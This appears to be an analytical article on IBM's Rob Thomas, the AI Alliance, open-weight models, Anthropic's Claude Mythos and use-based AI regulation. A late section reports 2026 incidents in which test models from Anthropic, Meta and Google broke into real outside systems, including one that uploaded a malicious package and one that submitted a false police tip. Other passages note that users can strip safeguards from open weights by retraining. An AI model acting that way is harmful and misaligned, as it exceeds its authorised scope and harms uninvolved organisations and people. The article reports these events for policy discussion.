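# Rob Thomas of IBM on open-source AI, regulation and trust

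## Rob Thomas, IBM and the founding of the AI Alliance

Rob Thomas is IBM's senior vice president for software and its chief commercial officer. He publicly advocates open AI, arguing that companies should build on models they can inspect and govern, and that much of the fear of AI is misplaced. IBM makes a similar case, mainly through the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and public bodies that it launched with Meta, the owner of Facebook, in December 2023. Several statements that people link with Thomas came from colleagues, including the chief executive, Arvind Krishna, and Darío Gil, who ran IBM's research division at the time.

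### Thomas's career and IBM's stake

Thomas has worked at IBM since 1999, according to the Potomac Officers Club's trade profile *Rob Thomas*. He began as a consultant in Atlanta and then New York, and O'Reilly's conference biography *Rob Thomas* credits him with founding the IBM practice that advised companies on moving onto the internet. He then moved to the chip business. In the IBM podcast *Using AI to Rethink the Way Work Gets Done* (2021), he told the writer Malcolm Gladwell that a job for Nintendo changed his career. IBM was designing the processor for the Wii games console, and it struck him that IBM would design the chip once while billions of copies of the software for it would be distributed, which made him wonder whether he was in the wrong business.

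He moved to IBM's software arm in 2007 and worked on data and analytics, according to InsiderTrades' *Robert David Thomas net worth and biography*. He later spent more than three years as general manager of Data and Watson AI, a unit of over 7,000 people, before taking charge of cloud and data software in April 2020. Channel Futures' *IBM Makes Key Executive Changes, Taps Rob Thomas as Chief Commercial Officer* (2023) reported that Krishna promoted him to chief commercial officer in January 2023, while the previous head of IBM Software prepared to retire. According to Vanderbilt University's *Rob Thomas*, he now runs the software business from product design to development and is responsible for IBM's revenue and profit worldwide, including sales and partnerships. He has overseen acquisitions worth more than $30 billion and written four books, including *The AI Ladder*.

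Thomas is responsible for what IBM sells as well as what it builds, which gives him a stake in the argument about openness. IBM gives away the weights of its own Granite models and earns its money from the watsonx platform, which customers use to build and govern AI applications, and from consultants who fit models to a customer's business. Customers who can download good models for free have more to spend on the platform and consulting, but a rival that offers the best models only through its own service can sell its own platform and consulting with them.

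Thomas had already made a related complaint about cloud computing in the 2021 podcast, where he compared the large cloud providers to the Hotel California because customers could bring their data in easily but faced enormous fees to take it out. IBM sells software that runs across several providers' clouds, so it gains when customers can move. Its AI business had more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to *IBM CEO Krishna* (Millward, 2026). IBM's commercial interest doesn't make the case for openness wrong, but Thomas would have reason to make that case even if the evidence were poor, so the evidence needs checking separately.

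### Open code, open weights and closed models

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use, change and share. IBM has long experience with it. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) describes the company as an early supporter of the open-source operating system Linux in the 1990s.

The idea fits AI imperfectly, because what a language model does depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and the code that runs them can be quite short. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its maker publishes the training data and code. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service, so it can change the model, watch how people use it or cut off a customer.

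Publishing a model's weights differs from publishing source code in two ways. A programmer can read source code, find the line that causes a fault and see why. Nobody can do that with weights, which are billions of numbers. Researchers can probe them, and having them helps a great deal, but they don't explain the model's behaviour. Anyone can also rebuild a program from its source code, but to reproduce a model, a developer would need the training data, the training code and a large amount of computing power.

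But weights are easy to alter. A company can train a downloaded model further on its own documents, which is a large part of the commercial appeal. A user can remove the maker's safeguards the same way, a risk that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI singled out. The maker cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Computer scientists disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to count as open source. Anthony Annunziata is IBM's director of AI open innovation and its lead on the Alliance. His September 2024 slides, *Open Source AI*, describe practitioners converging on the architecture, trained weights and documentation as the minimum for an open-weight model. That minimum leaves out the training data, so a bank that adopts a model on those terms can test it, adapt it and keep it on its own machines, but cannot check what data it was trained on.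 This gap is awkward for Thomas, who promotes openness on the ground that customers can inspect what they buy.

### The launch in December 2023

IBM and Meta announced the Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other founding members and collaborators. *Champion for Openness*, an article on the launch, counted 57. The group included chipmakers (AMD, Intel, Cerebras), established technology companies (Dell, Oracle, Sony), AI start-ups such as Hugging Face and Stability AI, and roughly two dozen universities and research bodies. NASA, the US National Science Foundation and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also joined.

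In its launch announcement, the AI Alliance said its members would build benchmarks and evaluation tools, including a catalogue of vetted tools for safety and security. They would also work on open models in many languages and for scientific use, and on software that lets AI run on a wider range of chips. The Alliance also planned teaching and research, and material to inform politicians and the public about risks, benefits and "precision regulation", IBM's name for rules that apply to the uses of AI rather than to the models. Futurum Group's analyst note *The Push for Open Systems* remarked that much of IBM's own earlier language appeared in the Alliance's goals.

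The announcement included plans for working groups run by members, a governing board and a technical oversight committee, but Gil told Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, that the members were still settling the details of governance and might set up a separate nonprofit. He was clearer about the purpose, complaining that the past year's conversation about AI had centred on a very small number of institutions. He answered "You know who" when Weiss asked which ones, and did not name them.

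Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, among others, from the Alliance's membership list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had already formed their own group, the Frontier Model Forum. The Alliance therefore began with many of the people who use, study and supply AI, but few of the companies then building the most capable models. Meta, which develops the Llama models, was the main exception.

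There is no public record that Thomas had a say in creating the AI Alliance, so it would be a mistake to call him a founder. The launch announcement quotes IBM's Krishna and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and does not mention Thomas. The reporters who covered the launch spoke to Gil, to Sriram Raghavan of IBM Research and to Chris Padilla, who led IBM's government affairs and accused the Alliance's rivals of seeking regulatory capture. Annunziata has the best documented claim to having organised the Alliance. *Anthony Annunziata*, a speaker's biography from The AI Conference, credits him with leading its creation and its launch with Meta. Thomas may well have been involved, since he ran the software business that stood to gain from the project.

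### What the Alliance has become

Membership has grown steadily. Annunziata's slides gave 117 organisations in 22 countries in September 2024. The AI Alliance (2025) counted more than 180 in June 2025, and IBM's *AI Alliance Announces Expansion to Indonesia* (2026) reported 195 members in 29 countries in February 2026. Stony Brook University's event notice, *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, put membership at 205 by July 2026, with more than 30 open projects. These counts show that openness is a popular cause but give little indication of how much work each member does.

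The projects are mostly modest and specialised. In 2024 members were assembling training data sets of known origin under the name Open Trusted Data Initiative. A group led by Aitomatic, an industrial AI company, made SemiKong, which the AI Alliance describes as the first open-source language model for the semiconductor industry. The AI Alliance's *Blogs* report work on testing geographic models and AI agents. In November 2026 they also reported a reference design for a nationally controlled AI system in India, which IBM published with two Indian partners.

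Project Tapestry, which the Alliance launched in April 2026, is much more ambitious. It aims to build an open frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, that many institutions train together without pooling their data. Each site trains the model on its own data and sends out only the updated weights. The project merges the weights from all sites and returns the improved model, which each partner can then adapt and own.

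The first trial finished on 1 September 2026, with four sites across India, Australia and the United States. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, training worked across sites without any data moving, and when one site dropped out the others carried on. But when the sites merged their updates half as often, for the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more computing power than the Australian one, finished training on its data early and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. In a separate experiment, further training on material from a particular culture changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

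This is useful engineering, but it is far from a frontier model. The Alliance plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. The frontier-scale effort would follow in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the partners find enough money, data and computing power.

In June 2025, the Alliance incorporated as two nonprofits. One is a research and education body under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities. Its application for recognition by the tax authorities was still pending in November 2026. The other is a trade association under section 501(c)(6), which covers business leagues and allows far more lobbying. The Alliance now sells membership of the association in tiers from Silver to Platinum, with a cheaper tier for start-ups. The dues pay for policy work, including briefings for Congress. On its membership page, the Alliance warns that regulation could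 block open models, which it describes as a major threat.

Meta's role in the Alliance's leadership has shrunk. The plan in 2025 was for Annunziata and an unnamed Meta representative to chair both boards together. By August 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed Annunziata as chairman of the research body and nobody from Meta on either board. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the launch, is the Alliance's chief science adviser, but he has left Meta and now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs. In late November the Alliance listed no IBM board member either, so three years after the launch neither founding company had a named seat on the boards. The reason is unclear. Both companies are still involved: Meta is listed as a member organisation, and an IBM researcher in Zurich leads the Alliance's European work. For Meta, a co-founder, the loss of a board role is a marked retreat,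 though a change in board membership is weak evidence of a company's view of open models.

### Criticisms and replies

The most lasting complaint about the Alliance concerns the word "open". In *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, Lazzaro (2023) noted that researchers had that summer called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". She suspected that Meta, having failed to meet the accepted standard, was now trying to change it. Raghavan replied that the Alliance had no fixed definition yet, that openness comes in degrees, and that a working group would define those degrees and decide what should always be open.

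That describes the problem fairly, since releasing weights alone is different from releasing them with data and code. But it does not answer the charge of mislabelling, which a company can avoid immediately by writing "open-weight". LeCun has since conceded part of the point. While promoting Tapestry, he observed that most of the world only downloads the finished models and that almost nobody shapes how they are made.

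Lazzaro also asked whether the effort would mainly benefit large incumbents, though she thought the presence of CERN, the Linux Foundation and more than a dozen universities gave some balance. Raghavan stressed the members' combined resources, including research budgets in the tens of billions of dollars and millions of students. But the members already had these resources and had not pledged them to the Alliance. Commercial interest was present from the start, and the trade association has made it more explicit. Its members do not have an equal say: Platinum members get a seat on the committee that steers policy, Gold members get a vote for that committee, and the benefits listed for Silver members and start-ups include neither.

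The launch announcement listed projects but no obligations for members, and Clegg said in his statement that the Alliance would help "whether models are shared openly or not". A company could join and keep its best model closed. Futurum Group doubted that the work on standards would move quickly, because such work depends on broad agreement and can take years. Under the plan Lazzaro described, the Alliance would run on projects that members started and managed themselves and that others could join if they wished. This arrangement probably explains why so many organisations signed up, but it also means that the Alliance has little power over any member, including its two founders, that changes its mind about openness.

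## The case for open models and the case against

Thomas has made three main arguments for open AI. In 2024 he talked mostly about power, in 2025 about customers, and since April 2026 about security. The first two are easier to defend than the third.

### Concentration and lock-in

In June 2024 Malcolm Gladwell asked Thomas on stage what he meant by "open". Thomas answered that in technology the word has only one definition, open source, where anyone can see the code, get it and contribute to it. In the recording, Smart Talks with IBM's *AI & The Productivity Paradox* (2024), a paid IBM advertisement, he also said it would be very bad for the world if a handful of companies held AI. He worried partly about political influence, claiming that companies were in Washington every week seeking rules modelled on themselves, and compared them to the railroads that took over their own regulator.

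Releasing a model's weights spreads control over how people use it. A university or government with a copy can keep running it whatever the maker later decides. Releasing weights does much less to change who makes models. Thomas guessed in the same conversation that only five to ten companies in the world trained models, and a free download doesn't give anyone else the money or computing power to join them. If those companies stopped releasing weights, everyone else would keep the copies they had but gradually fall behind.

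In Futurum Group's *IBM's Rob Thomas on Generative AI, LLMs, and the Path to Value*, from the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Thomas argued that open source makes it easier for companies to get started because developers of any skill level can contribute to it. He also said that many companies fear being stuck forever with the language model they choose, and that open source "prevents lock-in".

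A company that builds on a closed model is exposed if the supplier raises its prices, retires the version the company relies on or cuts it off. With an open-weight model, the company can move the same model to another host or to its own machines. This reduces lock-in, but "prevents" is too strong, because a company also builds tests, instructions, staff habits and governance software (some of it sold by IBM) around a model, and these are costly to move whoever owns the weights.

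David Cox, who runs AI models at IBM Research, claims more cautiously in *Open Source Wins* that open development reduces the odds of lock-in. He also complains that major developers have released "so-called open models" without disclosing how they trained them, and under licences that cap users' revenue. Such a licence can restrict a customer even when the weights are on its own server.

### Claude Mythos and Thomas's reply

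On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

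Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software before others had similar models. It named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and six others as launch partners, but not IBM. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

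Thomas (2026) replied two days later in *Open Source, After Mythos*. He begins with a pattern he sees in the history of software, in which a technology starts as a product, becomes a platform that others build on, and ends up as infrastructure that institutions depend on. He grants that closed development can suit a product, because one company can move fast and control the whole experience. But he argues that once institutions depend on a technology, how it is built, governed and inspected matters as much as what it can do, and that no single company can anticipate every failure or hostile use. He takes Mythos as a sign that AI is now becoming infrastructure.

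Thomas then argues that security at this scale improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment. He says open source does not remove risk, but it lets more people examine a system, test its assumptions and harden it. He is therefore wary of leaving the understanding of models like Mythos to a few companies. He adds that openness moves value "up the stack", away from the base model and towards reliability, trust, industry knowledge and systems integration. Wide access also lets more researchers, start-ups and governments influence what gets built, which he thinks makes the technology more legitimate. He concludes that openness is a design requirement for AI.

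Thomas's argument is weakest where it moves from infrastructure to openness. Plenty of infrastructure is closed. The large cloud services run on open-source software such as Linux, but their operators keep the services closed, and customers rely on contracts, audits and regulators. Infrastructure needs outside scrutiny, and publication is only one way of getting it. Thomas also never says whether Anthropic should have published the weights of Mythos, which is the hard question. Mythos is an odd example of AI becoming infrastructure, since only about 50 organisations could use it.

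Thomas's claim about value is plausible, though the layers where he expects value to accumulate closely match what IBM sells. The argument from legitimacy is stronger. Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos, so a small country's government that wanted to use it to protect its systems had to ask a private American company for access.

### The risks of releasing weights

Wrongly releasing a model is a worse mistake than wrongly withholding it, because a company cannot recall published weights. Withholding a harmless model delays its release by some months, but the effects of releasing a dangerous one last for as long as anyone keeps a copy. This is a reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a new capability is.

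Publishing a model also removes most of its maker's safeguards. The maker of a closed model can filter prompts and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. These checks run on the maker's servers, so a downloaded copy doesn't include them. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and users can undo that.

Attackers and defenders would get a published model on the same day, but defenders need more time to benefit from it. An attacker needs one flaw that works, while a defender has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, test it and get users to install it. Anthropic reported in its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. Some of the people who maintain open-source projects, often as volunteers, had asked the company to slow down. Better tools for finding flaws may make software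 much safer in the long run but still help attackers more in the meantime.

Anthropic added that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop serious misuse of such a model. It also expected many companies to develop equally capable models soon. That limits the case for restriction, because holding a model back would only delay the danger, and the delay helps only if defenders make use of it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this debate, since it sells access to closed models and gets good publicity from saying a model is too dangerous to release.

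### How far the software analogy holds

Anyone can propose a fix to an open-source program, others can check it, and users can install the new version. This works much less well with a model's weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Fixing a model usually means training it further, which may disrupt its other behavior, and the old copies stay in circulation.

Old copies of faulty software survive too, but the fault usually endangers the people running them, which gives them a reason to update. Someone who wants a model for breaking into networks has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses to help.

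Thomas's argument therefore works for only some dangers. If a model gives its users wrong answers, leaks their data or has hidden behaviour planted in training, outside scrutiny helps, and users will want the fix. But when the danger comes from something the model does well, scrutiny can measure it but not remove it. Mythos posed this kind of danger, and Anthropic restricted it for that reason.

Outside researchers can learn a great deal from open weights. They can keep running the same version without the maker changing it, so others can repeat their results. They can record a model's internal activity while it answers, alter parts of it and see what changes. They can also measure how much retraining it takes to remove the safeguards, which is worth knowing before anyone publishes a stronger model. With a closed service, they usually see only the answers, and they work on the company's terms.

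Cox warns that a developer can easily poison a model by training it on compromised data, so the scrutiny Thomas wants requires access to the training data as well as the weights. Developers could allow much of that scrutiny without a public release by giving independent researchers supervised access to the weights and training records.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing has become a large test of what scrutiny achieves, although in ordinary software rather than models. A flaw in OpenBSD survived for 27 years while the code was public, so letting people look was not enough. But public code also allowed Anthropic to examine it, and the maintainers then fixed the flaw.

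The wider record is less encouraging. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software and reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects. Maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That number had grown by only 15 since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the gap between VulnCheck's figure and Anthropic's to Anthropic's broader measure, which includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic's figure seems the better measure of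 repairs, but both are small compared with the number of reports.

Neither figure includes what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. According to Anthropic, Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla pays people to maintain it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel, which also has many paid developers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. The shortage seems to be of people to check and repair code rather than of access to it.

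Poor reports make the shortage worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low in severity. Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that rate includes duplicates and flaws maintainers do not intend to fix.

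Thomas named active maintenance and serious governance as conditions for secure open software. The Glasswing figures suggest that maintenance is now the harder one to meet. Publishing the weights of Mythos would have let every project scan its own code, but it would also have added to the repair backlog and let attackers search for the same flaws. The figures also weaken the case for restriction, because open-source maintainers have so far used the head start to fix only a few hundred flaws, though the partners probably fixed many more.

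### Attacks in 2026

So far, the increase in newly found flaws has not made the average flaw more likely to be attacked. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reported that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, against about 48,000 in all of 2025. VulnCheck put the share that attackers exploited at about 1.4%, roughly the same as before. But if the share holds steady while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubles.

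Google's researchers, who count far fewer cases, also found a rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that they counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. They attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, rather than to a surge in attacks on previously unknown flaws.

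Only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic have been exploited. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But defenders heard about most of these flaws first, and successful restriction would also produce a low rate of attack.

The most direct evidence about open models comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) describes a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the rise to widely available hacking software, which attackers ran with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who resell access to closed models. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that were easy to detect, and that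 ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This counts against Thomas, because open models are already making attacks cheaper. It also shows that keeping the weights secret does not stop criminals from using a model. The remaining difference is that a company can close a reseller's account once it discovers the reselling, but nobody can revoke a model that has already been downloaded.

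Experience with cheap models may be a poor guide to what would happen if someone published the weights of a frontier model. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. The NCSC called the result a significant step up in capability.

Matt Hicks, who runs IBM's open-source software subsidiary Red Hat, expects AI to leave open-source software more secure. He told Millward (2026), in *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks*, that transparency "drives hygiene" because developers have to improve their processes when anyone can find a weakness. But he also described a change that fits badly with Thomas's essay. Open-source developers used to describe flaws openly because they were often difficult to exploit. AI has made many of them trivial to exploit, so Red Hat now tries to release patches first and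 shares the details only within smaller trusted circles.

Red Hat has good reason to do this. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reported that attackers began exploiting newly catalogued flaws in an open-source medical records system within 24 hours. Still, Red Hat, an IBM company, is practising temporary concealment for the sake of security, which is also the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. IBM and Red Hat also have a commercial interest, because they sell Lightwell, a service that patches open-source software. In promoting it, IBM (2026) warned that frontier models can help attackers find and exploit unknown flaws in minutes.

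Hicks may well be right about code, but his optimism depends on developers being able to issue a patch. A patch can't remove a capability from model weights that an attacker already has.

### Staged and vetted access

A developer has options between publishing a model's weights and keeping the model to itself. Anthropic has widened access in steps. It started with about 50 partners, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for. The same month, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for open-source projects that ask for them, which give maintainers the model's findings without giving them the model.

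A developer could also delay publishing weights until patches exist for the most important flaws or other open models are as capable. By then, publication would give attackers little they did not already have.

Vetted access answers much of the safety objection to open models but satisfies less of Thomas's case for them. An approved user still depends on one supplier, and that supplier chooses who gets access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually run projects like Glasswing, which would make the choice of users more legitimate. Delayed publication fits Thomas's case better. A bank that wants to avoid lock-in needs a good model it can keep, and last year's model is probably good enough for most business uses. Thomas could accept restrictions on the few most dangerous models and keep nearly all of his commercial argument.

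Supporters of open weights should moderate their position if investigators trace serious attacks to downloaded models and show that the attackers could not have carried them out with the tools they already had. A jump in the share of flaws that attackers exploit, soon after someone published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, would also be strong evidence against that position.

The case for restriction would weaken if most AI-assisted attacks turned out to use resold access to closed models, because withholding weights would then prevent few attacks. It would also weaken if someone built safeguards that survived determined retraining, or if outsiders with open weights kept finding serious faults that the makers had missed. If maintainers keep fixing only a small share of the flaws Anthropic reports, the time gained by restriction is also much less useful.

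## Whether to regulate uses of AI or the models themselves

IBM wants governments to regulate what people do with AI and to leave the underlying models largely alone. Thomas does not seem to have made this argument in public, and his own remarks on regulation are few and general.

In January 2025 an interviewer asked Thomas what he hoped for from the incoming Trump administration. He answered "less regulation", but the transcript from Futurum Group shows that he was talking about a climate in which companies could grow, hire and make acquisitions, not about rules for AI. At an investors' conference in October 2026 he said the industry should have "the right safeguards", according to CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Robert Thomas*, though he doesn't specify them in the passage quoted there.

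Thomas's essay on Mythos gives regulators a reason to look at the models themselves, since much of the building and inspection he cares about happens before any customer uses one. He doesn't call for a law, but a rule that covers only uses would give outsiders no right to inspect a closed model.

### The railroad analogy

Thomas's most specific argument about regulation draws on the history of the Interstate Commerce Commission. In his 2024 conversation with Gladwell on Smart Talks with IBM, he said the US government created the Commission to protect farmers from the railroads' shipping charges, but the railroad lobby then took it over and used it to raise prices. He feared the same kind of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it, if governments built AI rules around the principles of one or two companies.

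Thomas dated the Commission to the early 1900s, but Congress created it in 1887. It was weak at first, and Congress gave it clear power to cap rates only in 1906. Historians disagree about whom it served. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad executives wanted federal regulation because it would end their price wars. Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that after 1906 the Commission sided with the railroads' customers and held rates so low that the railroads could not raise enough capital.

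Regulatory capture describes later decades better. From 1935 most trucking companies needed the Commission's permission to carry goods between states, and existing carriers, including railroads, could object to newcomers. These rules protected the incumbents from competition until Congress loosened them in 1980.

If Thomas is right about the history, it supports a warning against licensing, since the trucking permits kept competitors out. It gives much weaker support to IBM's alternative of regulating the uses of AI. The Commission mostly regulated a service and its price, and on Thomas's account the industry still captured it. The banking and health regulators who would enforce rules on the uses of AI also face lobbying.

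IBM lobbies too, and Fortune (2020) reported that it had been working with the first Trump administration on its approach to AI regulation since the previous summer. Padilla accused the Alliance's rivals of seeking regulatory capture, and told O'Brien that they were copying Microsoft's old resistance to open-source programs that competed with Windows and Office. He may have been right about their motives, but the rules IBM prefers would also benefit IBM.

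Industry leaders can also use their influence to stop rules, rather than to produce burdensome ones that shut out rivals. They did so in May 2026, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

### IBM's "precision regulation"

IBM set out its approach in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc of its policy staff. They proposed that companies appoint an official responsible for AI ethics, assess each system's potential for harm, disclose its purpose, explain decisions that significantly affect people, and test for bias and security before and after sale. The duties would grow with the risk, which depends on the intended use, how automated the system is and how heavily people rely on it.

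The paper divides responsibility between "providers", who contribute research and tools, and "owners", who train, control or operate the models in commercial use. This division made sense when banks often trained their own models. Now one developer may train a model that thousands of other companies operate, and the paper's categories don't make clear how to divide responsibility between the developer and those companies.

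Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, took the proposal to the US Senate in May 2023. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, compared AI to a wrench, which can help assemble a desk or an aeroplane. The rules for each product depend on how it is used, not on the wrench that helped assemble it. She asked Congress to define high-risk uses, require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and make companies assess the impact of high-risk systems. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency to license the most capable models.

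But Montgomery also wanted developers to disclose how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on. This requirement would apply however the model was used, so IBM's proposal covered models as well as uses.

In her written answers that June, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, she added that rules should apply to whoever can best fix the problem. She wanted federal law to override similar state laws, and agencies rather than private lawsuits to enforce the new rules. People could still sue under ordinary law, which she thought could handle most questions of liability.

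### One model, two uses

Montgomery contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that helps decide who gets credit. Under IBM's scheme, the two would face different requirements even if they ran on the same language model. The company running the chatbot would make a brief assessment and tell users that they were talking to a machine. The bank using the credit system would document a detailed assessment, test whether the system treats groups of applicants differently, explain refusals and keep testing while the system ran.

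Regulating AI by use is sensible. A restaurant guide that recommends a bad dinner does less harm than a bank that refuses a mortgage, and the bank has the loan records that would reveal an unfair pattern. The bank can also stop using the model. A single rule for the model would probably be too strict for the guide or too lenient for the bank.

Now suppose the model learned in training to treat certain neighbourhoods as bad risks. Every bank that uses it may inherit the fault. Each bank can look for the pattern and perhaps correct its own system, but the developer is best placed to find the cause and fix the model for everyone.

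Regulating uses works worst when someone persuades the restaurant chatbot to help break into a computer network. Recommending restaurants is a low-risk use, so the company that runs the guide has few obligations under IBM's scheme. Yet the model has the same abilities there as in the bank. The guide's owner could add filters, but a small company is unlikely to know what a frontier model can do or how attackers get around its safeguards.

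### What Krishna has accepted

Krishna's statements have varied more than IBM's slogan suggests. At the 2024 Milken conference he compared regulating AI technology to regulating dial-up modems in 1995, as Jacobino reported in *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*. In the same answer he said developers should be accountable for what their models can do. That month Paul Burton, IBM's general manager for Asia Pacific, told The Jakarta Post (2024) that governments should regulate the uses of AI and the people who deploy it, but not its development.

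In an essay published by IT-Online, Krishna asked for rules on high-risk uses, legal accountability for both creators and deployers, and no licensing. He argued that licensing would raise costs, hurt small and open-source developers and entrench a few companies. He offered computer chips as a precedent, saying that governments have never licensed the invention of new chips and regulate only how, when and where people use them. Since 2022, however, US export controls have restricted the most powerful AI chips partly on the basis of their technical performance, because a seller often can't know what a buyer will eventually do with them, and the same is true of general-purpose models.

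By October 2025 Krishna was putting more weight on existing law. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy*, he said that fraud and consumer protection laws could already be used against people who purposefully misuse AI. He supported federal legislation and regretted that an attempt to suspend state AI laws had failed. Two months later President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking such laws, as Brady (2025) reported in *CEOs usually favor less regulation*. Montgomery had paired overriding state law with new federal duties. Krishna named no such duties in the published interview, and without them overriding state law mainly removes rules.

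IBM CEO Arvind Krishna became more willing to let officials examine models after Anthropic announced Mythos. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, from May 2026, he accepted national-security reviews if officials finished them within days or a few weeks. In June he welcomed Trump's new order on AI and cybersecurity. CEOInterviews.AI's *Arvind Krishna on AI regulation* quotes him supporting light guardrails that let the government step in when it has evidence that something may be too dangerous.

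That is a mild form of model-level regulation. Krishna still disagrees with supporters of licensing about what happens by default. They would make a developer wait for approval, while he would let the developer go ahead unless officials find a reason to intervene. But to find one, officials need access to the model and people able to test it.

### Harm before anyone deploys a model

A series of accidents in 2026 gave the best evidence for regulating developers directly. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software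 repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Other developers had similar accidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Meta and Google had confirmed intrusions by their models.

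Rules based on how AI is used are poorly suited to these accidents. No bank or hospital had deployed the models for a high-risk purpose, and the organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part. Only the developers and their testing contractors could have isolated the tests. Krishna's point about existing law also applies little here, since he was talking about people who misuse AI on purpose.

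IBM could reply that testing a hacking model is itself a high-risk use, and that regulators could require anyone who does it to isolate the test. That would be a good rule, but it would regulate development, which Burton wanted governments to leave alone. Legal liability, which Krishna supports, would give developers another reason to be careful, but it applies mainly after the damage is done and only if the victim learns what happened.

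Victims of an AI accident may not learn of it for some time. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A duty to monitor tests and report accidents quickly would directly address such delays.

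The accidents don't make a strong case for licensing, though. The reported damage was limited, and a licence required only at release would not have prevented an accident in an earlier test.

### Europe and the United States

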